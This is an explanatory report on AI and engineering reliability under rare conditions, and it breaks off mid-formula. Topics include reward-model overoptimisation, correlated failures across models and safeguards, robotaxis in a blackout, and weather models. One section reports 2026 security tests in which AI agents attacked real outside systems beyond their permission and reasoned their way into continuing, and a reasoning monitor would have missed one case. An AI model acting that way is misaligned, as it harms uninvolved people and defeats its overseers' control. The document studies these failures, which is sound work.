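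Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the error is long-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. For any such distribution $Q$ with a finite average, any $M$, however large, and any positive $\epsilon$, however small, there is a distribution $P$ whose average exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from $Q$ is below $\epsilon$.

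The proof builds $P$ directly. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, scaling down everything else to make room. Since those scores are all above $t$, they add at least $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F_Q(t)}$$

where $\bar F_Q(t)$ is the original chance of scoring above $t$. For a long tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The gain of at least $c$ stays. Because $c$ can be any number, the average can be as high as one likes.

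For example, the figures below are for $c = 10$ and a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, which has an average of 2.

| Threshold *t* | Share of answers scoring above *t* | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 22 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 22 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 22 | 0.00002 |

In the last row, the new model behaves almost exactly like the old one 999,999 times in a million, but its average score is eleven times as high. If the scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.001 could raise the average by no more than about 0.04 standard deviations.

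If the true value $V$ is thin-tailed, a tiny divergence can improve it only by a tiny amount, so practically all of the gain in score must be error. The reward can rise without limit while the answers get no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means that training loses all its benefit, not that anyone comes to harm.

The same failure can occur without the penalty, when developers simply keep the answers that score above a very high threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently longer tail, the average value of the selected answers falls back to that of all answers. This happens for the same reason as in Taleb's example of two people with a large combined wealth, where one person almost always holds most of the total. Likewise, an extremely high score almost always comes from a very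 large error.

If true value $V$ and error $X$ are instead both thin-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one counterexample, $V$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model errs only on middling answers, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Middling answers with a large error are then more common than excellent answers, so they get the highest scores.

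### Do real reward models have long tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for long tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences generated by a language model, and those scores were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, but on balance consistent with a thin tail.

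Sampling like this reveals little about sequences rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the researchers also used a search method to look for inputs with unusually high scores. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model would almost never have written it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, a very small gain for 13 units of divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so it does not rule out better ones.

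These measurements weaken the case that catastrophic Goodhart affects current language models. The case is also weaker because the theorem proves only that bad solutions exist, not that training will find them. Yet earlier work found that too much optimisation against a reward model makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues, who cite this work, think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent in practice. If so, thin tails have not protected these models, and something other than the KL penalty must help explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

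Developers could also cap the reward to remove its long tail. This is harmless when extreme scores are only errors. But for an agent that trades shares, very large gains and losses are real, and a cap would give it no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Systems that react to one another

An unusual situation can also arise when systems interact, even if each one behaves as its designers intended. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the Flash Crash of 2010 to a feedback loop among trading programs.

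A simple model shows how a loop of this kind turns a small shock into a large one. Suppose that whenever a share price falls by 1%, a program sells enough to push it down by a further 0.15%. It then reacts to the fall it has just caused, and so on. If $g$ is the further fall that follows each 1% fall, the total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

With one program, $g$ is 0.15 and an initial fall of 1% becomes 1.18%. With five programs, the same initial fall becomes 4%, and with six it becomes 10%. With seven, $g$ is 1.05, so each round of selling is larger than the last and the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

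Each of these programs would seem mild and predictable if tested alone. The danger appears only when several run together, and it grows suddenly. The model illustrates this mechanism but does not reconstruct the events of 2010, because real traders do not respond in fixed proportions and some buy when prices fall. A loop also explains only how a fall grows, not what starts it.

Feedback can also make a proxy objective unreliable. A falling share price usually carries some information about what a company is worth, and a program that sells when the price falls relies on this. Once other programs cause most of the fall, the price mainly reflects their selling, so a program that still follows its rule competently no longer serves the rule's purpose.

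A single agent can also create a feedback loop. Langosco and colleagues note that each update to a learning agent's behaviour changes the situations it will learn from next.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted against real outside systems during security tests. They remained skilled and kept working on their assigned tasks, so the incidents look like mistakes carried out competently. It is less clear that the agents misunderstood their situation.

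Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving four versions of its Claude model. The company had asked each model, as an exercise, to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organisation's computers. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

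In July the company treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September, after a fuller investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

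The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched. The model went ahead much less often when investigators replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. In the original run, it stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

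The Claude Mythos 5 incident is the hardest to explain as a mistake. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs but rarely did so during the incident. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes.

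| Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the target was real | The model acknowledged this possibility far more often (88% against about 11% at one point) but was no less likely to act |
| Added one line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | The model never took the original action, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
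| Added a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the action | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |

Strong hints changed what the model wrote but had little effect on its actions, which suggests that a mistaken belief was not driving the behaviour. The fading effect of the reminder suggests another cause, which Anthropic calls momentum, where the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue. This feedback loop resembles the one among trading programs, except that a single agent is responding to the record of its own work.

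The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident under different conditions. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested agents with open internet access and some safety filters off, and discovered the problem on 28 July 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempted actions against outsiders by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. A configuration error had also left the tasks with no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches.

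In August, AISI was still unsure when, or how far, the agent had understood that its actions were real. Some of the agent's written reasoning suggests that it understood a good deal. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that a website was probably genuine, but adds that the agent still seems to have treated the people there as part of the exercise.

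The two sets of tests differed on internet access. Anthropic's instructions had ruled it out, so an agent that learned a system was on the internet also learned that it was outside the exercise. AISI had provided internet access on purpose, so a real target was not obviously off limits. An agent can be wrong about whether a target is real, whether it has permission, or how much either fact should count. Anthropic's replays suggest that Opus 4.7 was mainly wrong about permission. Mythos 5 often gave too little weight even to accurate information.

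Misreading an unusual situation is therefore at most part of the explanation. The software developer Simon Willison finds the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had switched off the filters and connected the agents to the internet. Those conditions explain why nothing blocked the actions, but not why a model that judged the website to be genuine still treated the people there as part of an exercise.

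Goal misgeneralisation is one possible explanation, though this is conjecture. In a simulated exercise there is nobody to hurt, so "solve the task" and "solve the task without harming anyone" lead to the same behaviour, just as "go right" and "get the coin" did. An agent trained on many such exercises could learn either goal. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, and more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

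The incidents also surprised the people running the tests. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. One of its safeguards, a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated.

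Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't establish what they would have done in a real environment.

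## What has reliability engineering learned about preventing catastrophes?

Aircraft, reactors and chemical plants can kill many people in one accident, so their engineers have spent decades studying failures that almost never happen. Their main technique is to put several imperfect safeguards between a fault and a disaster. This works extremely well when the safeguards fail independently, but much less well when they are vulnerable to a common-cause failure, in which one event disables them all. AI systems are especially prone to common-cause failures, because copies of a model share all its flaws and even rival models make many of the same mistakes.

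### The basic toolkit

Reliability engineers first measure how often something fails, per use or per hour of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) say that systems people's lives depend on are usually required to reach seven to nine nines of reliability for a mission of one to ten hours.

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what to fix, which they can't learn from a failure rate alone. For each part of a system, they ask how it could fail, what would cause that, what would happen next, how anyone would notice, and what could prevent or contain the damage. They usually then rank the failures so that severe, likely and hard-to-detect ones get attention first.

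*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts this method to AI. In its entry on "unsafe actions", the causes include excess permissions and the lack of any way to undo an action. One warning sign is an attempted destructive command, and the remedies include narrower permissions, an independent check on each action and human confirmation. The entry closely fits the accident at PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the company's database.

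FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, and it can include only failures that the analysts think of. Engineers therefore add protection that works even when they don't know exactly what will go wrong. One kind is redundancy, having more components than the job needs. A system with three sensors, for example, can use the reading that at least two agree on. With two sensors, it can't tell which one is wrong, but a disagreement still reveals a fault. In a Swedish railway system of the 1980s, two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

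Layered defence uses barriers of different kinds. In a nuclear power station, radioactive material would have to escape from the metal tubes around the fuel, then from a steel vessel, then from a concrete building. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up, so the protection depends on the layers having different weaknesses.

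### Three safeguards and one shared cause

Suppose an AI agent's dangerous actions must get past a filter, a monitoring program and a human reviewer, and each safeguard misses 1% of them. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same action is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, such as a convincing false explanation from the agent. That cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, so all three miss about one dangerous action in a thousand.

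In general, if $n$ safeguards each fail with probability $p$, and a share $\beta$ of those failures comes from a cause common to all of them, the chance that they all fail is approximately

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

Engineers call this the beta-factor model. For safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, it gives these figures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
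|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 99,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the third and fourth safeguards add almost no protection. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from 10% to 1% would help far more than adding any number of safeguards. The model is crude because real common causes often disable only some of the safeguards. Designers of a new system also rarely know $\beta$.

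Butler and Finelli show how much can depend on this unknown with an example of three programs that each run once a second, fail once in a million runs and vote on the answer. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1%.

They argue that it is reasonable to assume that failures from hardware wear are independent, because engineers can put processors in separate boxes with separate power supplies. But separation doesn't help against a design error, because every copy contains the error from the start.

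### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Three copies of a faulty program will all give the same wrong answer. From the late 1970s, computer scientists tried to avoid this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and a vote among the outputs decides the result. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing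 would not filter out the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted program. Each test represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that there would have been only about 127 such tests if the failures had been independent. On two of the 1,255 tests, eight programs failed at once.

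Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities.

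They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing may also catch random slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. Their conclusion was cautious because they had studied one short program written by students. They wrote that N-version programming might still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

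*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

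Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times on average. Ron and colleagues count this as strong evidence for voting, but their figures also show its limit. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, as expected if two of their three members had made the same mistake. Voting removed the errors that only one member made, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times, but it did not remove the shared mistake.

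### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Companies often use one AI agent to check another, and the second is often the same model with different instructions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often two such agents fail together. In 18,000 trials, one agent passed its work to another, and fixed rules scored both. When both agents were copies of the small model Mistral Small, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. If the two copies failed equally often, each failed in about 95% of the trials in which the other did, which is far worse than the 10% in the bottom row of the table.

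Sharing a model must account for part of the link between the two agents' failures, because replacing one copy with a different model significantly weakened it. Choosing that different model from another company made no further significant difference. The second agent may also have failed sometimes because the first gave it bad work.

Different models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

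Part of that last pattern may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the true answer. Better models may also have stopped making easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead everyone. In either case, buying the two best models is a poor way to get independent opinions.

A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have reached 95% even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote does not identify which one.

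AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 15% when the correlation is 0.77, and by 53% when it is 0.2.

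Most of these studies measure ordinary mistakes on tests. They don't show how often different models would fail together in a rare and dangerous situation, where shared failures could be more or less common than on the tests.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go.

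Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They had little trouble early on, but by evening they were sending confirmation requests faster than staff could answer, and cars waited in junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

During power outages in San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. and that the mayor sent five messages in three hours. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers had to move two more.

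KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so the figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars.

A simple calculation shows how a system that works well every day can seize up like this. In March 2026 Waymo said that it had about 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. Suppose that each request takes a minute to answer and that each of the 1,000 cars in San Francisco normally asks for help once an hour. About 16 operators would be busy at any moment, so 70 would seem generous. Now suppose that a blackout makes every car ask after each five minutes of driving. Even if all 70 operators worked only on San Francisco, a car would wait about eight minutes for an answer, and about 650 of the 1,000 cars would be standing still at any moment. Clearing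 the queue would take about 170 operators. (The times are invented, and only the numbers of cars and operators are real.)

Letting cars ask a person for help is a good safeguard when only one car needs help at a time. In the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help at once, and all of them relied on the same small staff. The outage also jammed the streets, which slowed the recovery of stalled cars, and the hotline meant to handle the remaining problems was overwhelmed too.

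A mobile network failure may have been another shared cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile service failed and that the cars lost contact with their base. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and does not mention a loss of signal, but both could have happened.

Anyone who knew the city could have foreseen the blackout, so for them it was not a black swan. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said "This is not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo introduced its confirmation rule when it had far fewer cars, and says the rule had worked in smaller outages. Nobody seems to have checked whether it would still work for the current fleet in a blackout this large.

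Waymo's product director has since told city officials that the company can now send a message to all its cars in a regional outage, so that they needn't ask before crossing, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That removes the queue, but one mistaken message could reach every car at once. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's 4 July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked California for tougher rules, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

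### Are such accidents inevitable?

The blackout fits the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with no slack in which to intervene. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, however rare they are. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds complexity. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, were a safeguard that ended up stopping traffic.

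Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check each other's work, and treated small errors as warnings. In a crisis, they let whoever was closest to the problem decide, regardless of rank. For example, even a junior sailor on a carrier can halt a landing.

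The two sides disagree most sharply about control. Perrow thought that tight coupling requires strict central control and complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, and that no organisation can do both. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carrier crews do both, by following the hierarchy in normal times and relaxing it under pressure.

Neither theory is easy to test. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, but a good record over a few decades cannot rule out a disaster that comes once a century. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because any accident seems to confirm it and any quiet period can be attributed to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's explained more of it.

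Even so, the theories conflict less than they seem to. An accident can be "inevitable" in Perrow's sense whether it happens once in ten years or once in a thousand, and good practice may determine which. After the blackout, the engineer Philip Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials, as a high-reliability organisation would. A drill with the whole fleet might well have exposed the queue.

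### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, thinks much of this debate confuses safety with reliability. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) treats them as different properties. As she had argued in earlier work, a system can have either property without the other.

Her best-known example of the first is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the leg sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew could happen. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Every part worked as designed, so more reliable parts would not have saved the craft. The Swedish railway signals illustrate the opposite case. If the two programs often disagreed, the trains would often stand still, but they would not collide.

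Whether the stalled robotaxis were safe depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. One confused car that stops and asks for help is safe, if a little unreliable, but hundreds of them stopped at junctions during a power cut can block a fire engine. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, and asks whether each of them has the information and authority to keep the others within safe limits.

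One could reply that safety is part of reliability, because a system that harms people has failed to do what its users require. Pan and colleagues take roughly this view. They count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the task succeeds, and they count a request for help as a success when the system has recognised that its reasoning is unsound. Under such a broad definition, the disagreement over whether reliability includes safety is mostly about words, but it has practical consequences when a company publishes a success rate that leaves out the harm.

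### Which methods carry over to AI?

Pan and colleagues conclude that engineers can keep most of their existing methods but must rethink what several of the terms mean.

| Method | Use with AI systems | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis | Listing how the model, its tools, its memory and its conduct can go wrong | Many failures arise between parts that each seem to work |
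| Accelerated testing, which stresses a product to make it fail sooner | Reworded questions, hostile data, broken tools | Stress no longer means heat or vibration |
| Failure rates in use | Counting errors in service | The unit may be miles, hours of work or uses of a tool |
| Reliability growth, which tracks whether repairs reduce failures | Comparing failures before and after a change | Retraining a model or tightening a rule counts as a repair |
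| Reliability case, a written argument that a system is dependable enough | Setting out the evidence for a stated use | The evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change |

Of these methods, FMEA carries over least completely to machine learning. Engineers can list the parts of a pump and say what each is for, but nobody assigned a purpose to each of the billions of numbers inside a language model. Pan and colleagues' entries for the model itself are mostly symptoms, such as overconfidence or invented sources. Their entries for tools, memory and permissions are closer to traditional FMEA because people designed those parts.

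Engineers need evidence that the components of a machine learning system fail independently before multiplying their failure rates, as in the calculation that gives one in a million for three safeguards. Citing the experiment with paired agents, Pan and colleagues advise engineers to measure how often components fail together. They also warn that an extra agent that only reprocesses the same information may lose some of it and add no real check.

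Even counting failures requires care when they are not independent. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when test cars in California left self-driving mode. On a standard calculation, which treats such events as independent, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. With the same correction, the declines at Cruise (about 7% a month) and Pony AI (about 14%) were still distinguishable from no change.

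Agents that use tools do not yet have comparable records. Collections of AI incidents rarely record how many times the same system worked, so researchers cannot calculate failure rates from them. Laboratory tests record both successes and failures, but mostly on simulated tasks or with faults the researchers introduced.

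## How reliable are current systems in rare and extreme conditions?

Evidence from weather forecasting, AI agents and driverless cars is mixed. The newest AI weather models forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based system, but several still underestimate the strength of the most intense storms. AI agents have become much more accurate since 2024 but only slightly more dependable. Driverless taxis with a good overall crash record kept entering closed freeway lanes. In each field, average performance predicts poorly where a system will fail.

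### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Weather services have long made forecasts by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model. They use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

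The ERA5 data used for training cover only a few decades, so a model will sometimes face a storm stronger than any it has trained on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation by training the AI model FourCastNet without any sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and, in total, a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept. They trained each version five times, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

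The versions trained on strong storms forecast how those storms would strengthen fairly well, though they slightly underestimated it. The version trained without them rarely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm in these data has a pressure below 970. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, but every forecast from this version showed Lee weakening at first. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

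The random deletion shows that a shortage of data was not the cause. Standard tests would have missed the problem, because all three versions did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. The version trained without strong storms even predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the one trained on all the data.

The model could apply some of what it learned about strong tropical storms in one region to another. Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked these storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. Both did much better in the missing region than the version trained without any strong tropical storms, and the one without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained version on 3 of the 13 storms there. Low-pressure storms from outside the tropics remained in all the training data but did not help. They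 get their energy differently, and their winds and pressures are related differently. So the model needed examples of strong tropical storms, even though it had seen equally low pressures in other storms.

The AI model GraphCast forecast Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar extremes had happened in other regions. This may be a natural example of the same transfer, which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls "translocation".

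The deletion experiment used only one model, partly because newer ones need more computing power to train. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way. They also checked whether the storms the model forecast obeyed a basic physical balance between wind and pressure. The storms did not obey it near the centre, but the version trained on the full dataset did no better, so building that rule into the model might not fix its forecasts of unseen storms.

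### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues in April 2026, made a much broader comparison. It counted a record whenever the weather at one location went beyond every value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this count, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same event in neighbouring places. Most of the AI models tested beat HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF, over all weather, but HRES beat them on the records at almost every forecast length.

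The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit. They also tended to miss the same records, so checking one AI model against another would have given limited protection.

Two papers from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that AI models cannot handle records. Their main objection is that the models in Zhang and colleagues' study produce a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of all the outcomes that could follow. If the local record is 40°C and tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 36°C or 42°C, that average is 39°C. A researcher who looks only at the days that broke the record will find this forecast three degrees too low every time, even though it was the correct average. HRES simulates one possible future, so its forecast isn't pulled towards the average.

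Zhang and colleagues knew that picking out record days can distort a comparison, so they also ran tests that counted false alarms. HRES still did better, but these tests also compared an estimate of the average with a single simulated future.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen scored 21% better.

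The physics-based ensemble also missed more records. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts then predicted records too often. Neither type of ensemble was reliable at individual weather stations, which measure the local heat people feel. The AI ensembles missed about half of the records there, and the physics-based one missed 62 to 63%.

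*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble as weather exceeded the old record by wider margins. For heat, the AI advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often, while for wind it shrank. All the advantages narrowed for forecasts further ahead, and some of the improvement came mainly from cases where no record was broken.

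Which heat records were broken in 2022 depends on the dataset. ERA5 contains about 623,000 and ECMWF's own operational analysis contains about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues found that their AI models clearly won when judged against the operational analysis and also came out ahead against station measurements, but results were mixed against ERA5.

These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A record temperature for London is ordinary in many other places, and a model trained on the whole world may have learned how such heat develops. By contrast, Sun and colleagues removed an entire kind of event from the tropics in the training data. Wessel and colleagues also say their results do not rule out problems in conditions outside the training data.

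Recent progress in forecasting cyclones with AI has been uneven. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. On 41 storms from 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. But FGN and GenCast, another leading AI model, both underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble's average error on them stayed below 10%. The AI models may have learned this bias from their ERA5 training data, which understates the winds in cyclones.

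More suitable training data can help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used it since its launch in June 2025. AI forecasts' tendency to underestimate wind speeds can therefore be corrected, though this required data chosen for that problem.

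### How dependable are AI agents?

For an AI agent, unusual conditions may be as simple as an oddly worded request or a tool that stops responding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced tool faults and changed the data format.

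They divided reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which it solves task $t$, its consistency of outcome over $T$ tasks is

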